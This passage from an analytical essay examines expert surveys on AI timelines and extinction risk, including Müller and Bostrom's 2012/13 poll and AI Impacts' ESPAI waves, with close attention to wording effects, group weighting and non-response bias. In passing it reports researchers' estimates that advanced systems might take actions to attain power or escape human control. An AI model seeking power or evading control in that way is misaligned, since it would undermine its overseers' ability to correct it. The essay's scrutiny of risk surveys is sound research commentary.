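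Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline, 20 gave philosophy, and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their technical expertise in AI at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the poll's own questions at 5.85.

### Dates for human-level AI and for superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents which lines of research might contribute most to HLMI, the poll's term for human-level AI, partly to get them to think about what such a machine requires before they named a date. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48 percent. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth at 40 percent. About 18 percent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

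People then gave the years by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent probability that HLMI would exist, assuming that scientific work continued without major disruption. These are the median answers:

| Chance that HLMI exists | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |

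The entry for 2022 means that the typical respondent thought HLMI had a one-in-ten chance of existing by then. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity* corrects the misreading that one researcher in ten expected it by then.

The overall median year for an even chance was 2040, the same as the AGI group's median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, but the AGI group sent in 72 of the 170 replies and pulled the overall median down to its own. The range in Müller and Bostrom's abstract, "around 2040-2050", describes the answers better than the single year does.

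The medians exclude everyone who ticked "never". Only two people did so for the 10 percent mark and seven for the 50 percent mark, but 28 did for the 90 percent mark, about one respondent in six. If those 28 were counted as later than any year, the 90 percent median would fall after 2075. Oddly, about 30 people said no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven said its chance would never reach 50 percent. Some of the 30 may have skipped the question about dates, or given their answer about methods as a protest.

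Müller and Bostrom then asked people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30. The 30-year median again differed between groups, at 90 percent for AGI, 60 percent for PT-AI, 55 percent for EETN and 50 percent for the TOP100, the most cited researchers.

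Müller and Bostrom report the answers as forecasts of superintelligence, although this question describes something slightly weaker, since it covers only most professions.

The only 30-year period in the questionnaire starts when HLMI arrives and concerns the development of a more capable machine, not a disaster. For a respondent who expected HLMI in 2050, it would run until 2080. Combining this period with the poll's figure for catastrophe gives a forecast that no respondent made.

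### The question about catastrophe

For the last question about AI, respondents again had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They estimated how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run" by dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. The table shows the mean probability for each.

| Group | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | On balance bad | More or less neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
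|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| AGI | 24% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 28% |
| EETN | 6% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| TOP100 | 8% | 13% | 19% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 18% | 13% | 17% | 28% | 24% |

The 18 percent in the bottom row is the average probability that respondents gave to the worst outcome. Some press reports wrongly presented it as the share of respondents who expected that outcome, writing "1 in 5 experts". Every group gave the two good outcomes a higher combined probability than the two bad ones.

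Müller and Bostrom published means for this question and medians for the others, and they gave no measure of spread. A mean of 8 percent among 29 people could come from 29 people who each said about 8 percent, or from two who were certain of catastrophe and 27 who put it near 1 percent. Readers of the paper therefore cannot tell whether the respondents broadly agreed or a few high answers raised the average.

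The questionnaire also did not define "existential catastrophe", and a respondent who had never met the term may have taken it to mean only something extremely bad. The comments respondents left at the end of the form, published by the organisers as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, show how much their ideas differed. Bill Hibbard wrote that the main problem was a small group of people using AI to dominate everyone else, rather than the end of humanity. That might count as extremely bad even if nobody died. David Davenport thought it likely that superior machines would replace humanity, and called this "probably a good thing". A respondent who agreed with him could have expected the human species to end and still put most of the 100 percent under "good".

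Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that there is no single "impact on humanity", because people differ about what is good and bad. He also asked what the impact should be compared with. A future with HLMI might be dangerous and still safer than one without it. Tom Ziemke complained that the form forced people who did not believe in HLMI to assume that it would exist, which would make their answers hard to interpret. His complaint is reasonable because someone who thinks HLMI is impossible has no considered opinion about its consequences, and may enter numbers only to complete the form.

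The answers are also hard to interpret because the question asked about HLMI, but the paper presents them under the heading "The impact of superintelligence" and its abstract mentions them straight after the forecasts for superintelligence. Suppose a respondent believes that only superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe and that it has a 50 percent chance of ever following HLMI. If she answers 8 percent, she must put the danger at 16 percent once superintelligence exists, because 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. The usual way of quoting the poll may in this respect understate respondents' fears about superintelligence.

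The question also set no date for the catastrophe, so the risk by any given year is lower than the answers suggest. The median respondent in the TOP100 gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2050. If HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, the group's 8 percent chance of existential catastrophe becomes at most 4 percent by that year, and less if the catastrophe takes time to develop. The same calculation for all respondents turns 18 percent into at most 9 percent by 2040. These figures are rough, since each multiplies a median from one question by a mean from another. They are about as close as the poll comes to a dated forecast, and they cover existential catastrophe, which does not have to mean extinction.

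### How the total depends on the groups

The 18 percent figure combines two groups that gave 18 and 24 percent with two that gave 6 and 8 percent. It would change considerably if the groups were weighted differently, and how to weight them is a matter of choice.

If every reply counts equally, the overall mean is

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17 percent.

If the four groups count equally whatever their size, it is (18 + 24 + 6 + 8) ÷ 4 = 14 percent. If each group counts in proportion to the number of people invited, EETN has the most influence instead of AGI:

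(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) ÷ 549 = 12 percent, to the nearest whole number.

The two technical groups on their own, EETN and the TOP100, come to 7 percent.

The first of these calculations should reproduce the published total of 18, but it gives 17. Rounding in the group means can hardly explain a whole point. The total may differ because some people skipped this question, more of them in the groups with low answers. The results page on the website of the PT-AI conference series has another figure, 19 percent. But the five outcomes on that page add up to 110 percent, which is impossible for an average of complete answers that each add up to 100. If the outcomes are scaled down to total 100, the 19 becomes 17. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between 7 and 18.

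There is no correct way to weight the four groups, because together they do not represent any larger population. Weighting by invitations corrects for the AGI group's high response rate, but it also counts the 26 Greek researchers who replied as 250. The 7 percent is the most relevant number for what established technical researchers thought in 2013, though it is based on only 55 replies. If one member of the TOP100 had answered 100 percent instead of 0, that group's mean would have risen by more than three points, so the difference between its 8 percent and EETN's 6 percent is not meaningful.

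The gap between the technical groups and the conference groups is probably too large to be an accident of that kind, and it has no simple explanation. Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups, but they also say that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work. Faster expected progress does not explain the gap either. The PT-AI group's date for an even chance of HLMI was eight years later than the AGI group's, and it was much less sure that superintelligence would soon follow, yet its figure for catastrophe was more than double the TOP100's.

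The PT-AI and AGI participants were all interested enough in large questions about AI to attend a conference. They may have thought harder about the dangers than their colleagues and understood them better, or people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to attend. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on the book for an online discussion, finds a similar pattern in public predictions of human-level AI. Researchers who worked on general AI gave dates similar to the more optimistic half of those given by AI researchers as a whole. The notes offer the same two explanations, bias and better understanding, and the poll results cannot show which is right.

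AGI participants gave a combined probability of 52 percent to the two extreme outcomes, extremely good and extremely bad, while the TOP100 gave them 28 percent. The TOP100 gave the highest probability, 40 percent, to an outcome that was "on balance good".

### The people who did not reply

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference but refused to take part in the poll. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, in a message that Müller and Bostrom quote with his permission. He thought that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even drawing up such a questionnaire was biased.

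If others who shared his view threw the form away, the replies overstate how seriously the field took the idea. Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this. In their letter to the TOP100, they asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, and admitted that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered. However, 71 of the 100 did not reply. The letter also mentioned that the results would appear in a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have put off some of the people they were trying to reach.

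Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than their group, with an average date of about 2025 for an even chance, against a group median of 2050. The one from PT-AI gave later dates than that group's median at every probability level, and put the 90 percent mark in the 2240s. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

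The concession matters because the other 25 still did not answer, and they presumably resembled Dreyfus most. The paper compares the three late replies with the rest only on dates. It does not report what the three thought about catastrophe, so the follow-up does not help to assess the figure people quote most.

The mean for the full TOP100 depends heavily on how the 71 members who did not reply would have answered. If all of them would have put the worst outcome at zero, the mean would be about 2 percent. If they would have answered like the AGI group, it would be about 19 percent. Neither case is likely, but the replies do not rule out either, and reweighting the four groups cannot make up for the missing answers.

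### What Bostrom made of it

Bostrom is more careful with the poll than many people who cite it. He introduces it as a way to get "a rough impression" of opinions that nobody had measured very carefully. He gives the median dates for all four groups in a table, then warns that the samples are small and may not represent experts in general. For comparison, he quotes an interview in which Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2100.

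For superintelligence and the long-run outcomes, Bostrom shows results only for the TOP100 and the combined sample. Readers can see that the most cited researchers differed from the whole, but not that the high figures from the two conference groups were the reason. The outcomes appear as a bar chart without percentages, so the famous 18 percent is not printed in the main text. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the bars show "renormalized median" responses, which are the median answers for each of the five outcomes, scaled so that they add up to 100. The paper's table gives means, so the chart should not be expected to match it.

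Bostrom also disagreed with his respondents. He thought a 10 percent chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. But he expected superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner than they did. He also considered extremely good and extremely bad results somewhat more likely than the poll suggested, and outcomes in between less likely. He argues for these views in the rest of the book, without relying on the poll.

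Bostrom writes that the surveys "do not let us draw any strong conclusion" because of small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of the opinions themselves. He does draw the weak conclusion that human-level machine intelligence has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, that superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and that a wide range of outcomes is possible, including some "as bad as human extinction". At the very least, he thinks the subject deserves a closer look.

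The paper makes stronger claims in places. It reports that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 percent, which the abstract rounds to "about one in three". This figure, too, is high largely because of the conference groups, which gave 35 and 36 percent. The Greek researchers gave 19 percent and the TOP100 gave 21, and more than half of that was for outcomes that were only "on balance bad". But Müller and Bostrom also stress that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. They end by arguing, without relying on the poll, that people ought to study the risks, because they know of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity.

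Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the book with a survey in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the American Association for AI sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf, asking when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of those who replied, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by Russell and a colleague, pointed out that this result was to be expected from the earlier poll. More than half of that poll's respondents had said it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence. Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger, had also chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni had asked only about timing, and someone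 who expects superintelligence in 40 years can be as afraid of it as someone who expects it in ten.

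## Large surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Müller and Bostrom chose their four groups by hand, two of which consisted of people who had attended a conference about thinking machines. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) surveys a less arbitrary group, researchers who have published papers at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People who say that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5 or 10 percent are usually quoting this survey.

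### How AI Impacts recruits and questions researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest wave, which took place in the autumn of 2023. The team looked for the email address of everyone who had published in the previous year at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. The earlier waves covered only NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The 2016 wave had 352 replies (21 percent), the 2022 wave had 738 (17 percent), and the 2024 wave had 1,580.

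Grace answered critics of the survey in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which explains how the team tries to reach researchers who have no special interest in the dangers of AI. The team sends each researcher a personal invitation, with a notice beforehand and many reminders afterward. The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. AI Impacts also pays respondents about 50 dollars each, which gives busy or indifferent researchers some reason to take part. Without payment, more of the replies would probably come from people who already care about the subject.

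The full list of questions is too long for one person, so each respondent sees a random selection. Most questions go to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. When only a few hundred people answered a question, the rest had never seen it, though some critics concluded that they had skipped it. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey.

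Random selection also lets researchers test the effect of a question's wording. If two random groups receive different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Near the end of the 2023 questionnaire, respondents saw one of three questions about extinction. The general version asked how probable they considered "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second version named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the general version but limited to the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

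| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The last two columns measure disagreement. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean, and the final column is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. For the general question, this gap is 19 points. The 25th percentile must lie between 0 and the median of 5, so the 75th must lie between 19 and 24. A quarter of respondents therefore put the risk at 19 percent or more, about four times the median. With so wide a spread, the median of 5 percent poorly describes what researchers as a group believe.

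All three versions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. A respondent who gave disempowerment a 9 percent chance and extinction 1 percent would have answered 10 percent. Each answer is therefore only an upper limit on the probability that the respondent gave to extinction itself.

Respondents asked about human extinction or disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about the same outcomes caused by advances in AI generally. The first event is a special case of the second, so it should have received a lower probability. Instead, its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the versions at random, and if the wording made no difference, a gap this large between the means would arise by chance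 less than 1% of the time.

The 2022 survey found the same pattern in much smaller groups. The general version had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 15.7 among 149 people, and the loss-of-control version had a median of 10 and a mean of 20.5 among 162. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the two versions might differ because different people answered them, with the true median near the divide between 5 and 10. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but the same gap among some 2,000 people a year later makes it less likely. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine and so more believable. If so, a few words can double the median, and anyone who quotes "10 percent" from this survey is using the wording that produced the highest answers.

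Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general version, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents may have expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. AI Impacts did not ask for the probability of extinction within 30 years, the period in the best-known warnings.

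### The outcomes of human-level AI

ESPAI also includes a version of Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run outcomes. Respondents again assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100 percent among five outcomes. In 2023 AI Impacts put the question to all participants, and 2,704 answered. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, lists the median and mean for each outcome. The last column below repeats the TOP100's means from the 2012/13 poll.

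| Outcome of HLMI | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | TOP100 mean, 2012/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 8% |

The mean for the worst outcome is close to the TOP100's 8 percent and half the 18 percent that Müller and Bostrom published for all their respondents. The surveys differ in how they define HLMI and describe the worst outcome, which was "existential catastrophe" in the earlier poll. Still, the answers from a broad sample of technical researchers support the suspicion that the conference groups raised the earlier overall figure.

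The 9 percent is hard to reconcile with the mean of 16.2 for the general extinction question. An "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction, and assuming that HLMI exists should make a catastrophe more likely, so the mean for the worst outcome should be at least as high as the mean for extinction. Random assignment of questions cannot explain the difference, because everyone was assigned the question about outcomes. Respondents who had to share out 100 percent may have thought about all the other possible outcomes and left less for the worst. Or some of them may not have regarded disempowerment as extremely bad. Grace and colleagues correctly emphasise that the medians agree, but the means suggest that the format of the question matters nearly as much as its subject.

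Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 64 percent gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. Of the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave the best outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A researcher counted in a headline about fear of extinction may therefore still expect AI to turn out well.

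The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. But the mean for the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, so the answers to the two questions do not consistently show that researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues between the two surveys, although Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

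### The share who gave at least 10 percent

Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The range spans the results of four questions and is not a margin of error. The question about the outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced the lowest figure, 38 percent. The three extinction questions produced between 41 and 51 percent. The highest figure must come from the version about loss of control, the only one with a median of 10 percent, because a question with a median of 5 percent cannot have more than half its answers at 10 percent or above.

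The body of the paper once describes these people as giving "greater than 10%", but this cannot be right for the top figure, 51.4 percent. The median was 10, so at most half of the answers can be higher than 10, and the count must include people who answered exactly 10. Including them can make the share much larger, because people tend to choose round numbers. On the question about outcomes, 58 percent gave the worst one at least a 5 percent chance and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. About a fifth of the respondents therefore gave at least 5 percent but less than 10, and most of them presumably answered 5.

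Fewer people gave really high probabilities. One in ten gave the worst outcome of HLMI at least 25 percent.

### What else the respondents believed

The 2023 wave also asked a random subset of respondents, about 670 people, how far other people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. Almost 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The same sample gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, so a good many researchers must have thought both that the danger was real and that most public talk about it was confused.

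Respondents also rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. More than 70 percent saw reason for "substantial" or "extreme" concern about the spread of false information, the manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing economic inequality. The spread of false information drew the most concern, at 86 percent. The question does not separate likelihood from severity, so someone could choose "extreme" for a harm that is almost certain but fairly mild, or unlikely but terrible.

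Some questions concerned steps in the argument for extinction. The survey summarised Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four percent of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

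Respondents were more doubtful that machines would try to gain power. They estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power, which Carlsmith's argument depends on, was the only trait with a median estimate below 50 percent. Respondents thought something like superintelligence could follow HLMI, though not immediately. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10 percent two years after HLMI and 60 percent after 30 years.

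About 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. The definition they saw included making AI systems easier to understand as well as studying existential risk, so supporters may not have been thinking of extinction.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The loss-of-control question shifted the answers by a few points, but wording had a far larger effect on the predicted dates. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI). Another 774 were asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

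| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all tasks (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do all occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The two dates are 69 years apart, and the earlier waves also had gaps of more than 60 years. The dates ought to be close together, because both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Since a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

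Grace and colleagues do not know the reason but suggest several. Only respondents asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. These concrete examples may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" would not. Some may also have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace people.

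A smaller change to the question also affected the answers. Some respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while others received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers with equal weight.

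These differences affect how the survey's undated risk converts into a risk within 30 years. By 2053, the chance of human-level AI is somewhat more than 50 percent on the HLMI curve and between 10 and 50 percent on the curve for occupations. If HLMI carries a 5 percent chance of an immediate, extremely bad outcome whenever it arrives, the 30-year risk is a little over 2.5 percent on the first curve and between 0.5 and 2.5 percent on the second. This calculation is crude because it combines a median with an averaged curve, and no respondent gave either result. But the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" may change the result severalfold, and nothing in the survey favors one over the other.

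### Thomas Dietterich's objection to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, because they presuppose an existential risk and ask people to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

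The complaint that respondents must assume HLMI will exist applies to the question about outcomes, as it did to Müller and Bostrom's, but not to the three questions about extinction. Those ask about "future AI advances", so a person who considers HLMI impossible and extinction absurd can answer 0.

The criticism that the wording presupposes the risk is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of an event suggests that it is worth considering, and someone who has never thought about it may write 5 percent when 0.01 percent would be closer to what she believes. AI Impacts replies that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. But all four mention human extinction, so if the mention itself raises the answers, it would raise them in every version, and the agreement among them would not reveal the effect. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents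 answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. This makes the questionnaire less one-sided than its critics suggest, but it does not show what people would have said without the prompt.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are less susceptible to this effect because they have more training with numbers. They add that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures, which suggests that familiarity would not lower the estimates. This second argument is weak because people who already fear a danger are also likely to think about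 it more. AI Impacts could test for the effect directly by first showing half of its respondents the odds of a few rare events.

### The 85 percent who did not reply

Dietterich's refusal, like Hubert Dreyfus's refusal to take part in the 2012/13 poll, also raises the problem of non-response bias.

AI Impacts defends its 15 percent response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but surveys sent to more people tend to get lower rates, and the same analysis would predict about 10 percent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent University College London-led survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. A normal response rate suggests that AI Impacts made a reasonable effort to get responses, but it does not show whether the 85 percent who did not respond hold the same views as those who did.

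Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the general ESPAI question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range and their mean was 50.5 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. The comparison is not exact, because the audience were not a sample of AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, their question had an additional condition, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the surveys. But they had also chosen to attend an event about the danger, while ESPAI's invitation does not reveal that the questionnaire deals with it. ESPAI's sample is clearly not self-selected in that way, though it could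 have a milder form of the same bias.

Paul Christiano estimated how much a milder bias would matter in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, in January 2024. About 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something as bad. Suppose such people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. Out of every 100 replies, the 40 from worried researchers then stand for only a third as many people per reply as the other 60 do, and the true share is

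(40 ÷ 3) ÷ (40 ÷ 3 + 60) = 18 percent,

which Christiano gives as 20. This would halve one of the survey's main findings.

The median is sensitive to differences in who replied. In the survey, 57.8 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 42.2 percent gave it less. If researchers in the first group were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as those in the second, they would make up just under half of all researchers, and the true median would be below 5 percent. It might still be 3 or 4 percent, so a bias of this size would hardly mean that researchers are unconcerned. But the claim that the typical AI researcher sees at least a 5 percent risk depends on a fairly narrow majority.

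### How well AI Impacts answers the charge of bias

AI Impacts offers several reasons to think the bias is small. Of those who began answering, 95 percent finished, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Even if the missing 5 percent were the least worried, and the least worried 5 percent of the others had skipped the extinction question, the median would stay at 5 percent. This answers the concern that sceptics gave up halfway, but it does not cover people who never began, including the roughly 15 percent who looked at the questions and left without answering any. AI Impacts notes that this last group could see only the first three pages, and that only the third mentions extinction.

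Some people do refuse to respond because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10 percent of non-respondents. She doubts that the share is so high and says the effect would be small anyway. It would be small if the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. Ten percent of non-respondents is about 8.5 percent of everyone AI Impacts reached. If all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share of researchers giving it at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 53 percent, and the share giving it at least 10 percent would fall from 38 to 35 percent. The median would not change. For it to drop below 5 percent, about one non-respondent in six would have to be someone who refused because of their opinions and puts the chance at zero.

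People who work on AI safety may also be overrepresented among the respondents. AI Impacts expects such people to report a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3 percent of respondents did. Even if all of these respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 percent, removing them would only lower the share who did so from 38 percent to 31 percent.

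AI Impacts relies most on the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, meaning that they had talked about it a few times at most or could not remember thinking about it at all. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. People who had hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire out of fear of extinction, or to have recognised the organisers' names. This is good evidence that the 5 percent median was not produced by people already worried about extinction.

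The finding answers only part of the objection. Dietterich has thought about these questions and rejects the way AI Impacts asks them, and if people like him are missing, a group who have thought little about the subject cannot represent them. A shared median is also weak evidence that two groups hold similar views, because so many people answer "5". On the question about outcomes, about a fifth of respondents gave at least 5 percent but less than 10. With a cluster of that size at 5, a group's median can be exactly 5 whether 31 percent or 49 percent of its members answer less than 5. And since respondents who had thought more gave higher numbers, the mean and the share above 10 percent may depend on them more than the median does. AI Impacts' reply therefore supports the headline figure of 5 percent much better than it supports the range of 38 to 51.

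These respondents' lack of interest helped AI Impacts show that its sample was not full of enthusiasts, but estimates from people who have barely thought about a question are weak evidence about the answer. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is would rather hear from people who have studied the argument, but their answers are the most open to the suspicion of self-selection.

Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the estimates.

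More than 1,000 researchers who had recently published at a leading AI venue, 38 percent of the 2,704 who answered, gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance. That count would stand even if every researcher who didn't respond disagreed. Grace claims little more than this for the survey. She writes that people often used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and that the answers disprove it. She considers the forecasts rough guesses that need more careful study.

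### The 2024 wave and a survey from November 2026

The results of the 2024 wave were still unpublished when Grace replied to her critics. AI Impacts has since released them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As in earlier waves, the respondents had published at top AI venues. They answered before the hacking incidents and public resignations of 2026, so even this wave does not show how researchers reacted to those events.

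In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reported the result on 7 November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and wrote that unease about the pace of development is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

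In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 675 people which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Some of the increase from 35 percent to more than half in 2026 could be due to differences in the questions and in who took part. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an option, and it asked people what would make them optimistic, not which policy they supported. If opinion did change that much in three years, the events of 2026 would be an obvious reason. As with the petitions, support for a slowdown need not come from a fear of extinction.

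## How answers change with who is asked and what is asked

In ESPAI, people who publish at leading AI venues gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Other surveys used much the same question with different people, or quite different questions with similar people. Their headline results range from 3 percent to 80 percent, but several of those figures are not probabilities.

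### People who work on preventing the danger

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters, surveyed the attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 percent, about the same as a typical ESPAI respondent's, to 95 percent, and nine people answered 70 percent or more.

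ESPAI's question was about AI, but the summit's question did not name a cause, so attendees could also count nuclear war or an engineered plague. At least one respondent did have nuclear war in mind. AI is probably the main fear at such a meeting, so this difference can explain only part of the gap. Timing may explain a little more. The typical attendee saw a 50 percent chance that by 2033 machines would be able to do over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected this sooner tended to give a higher risk, though the link was weak.

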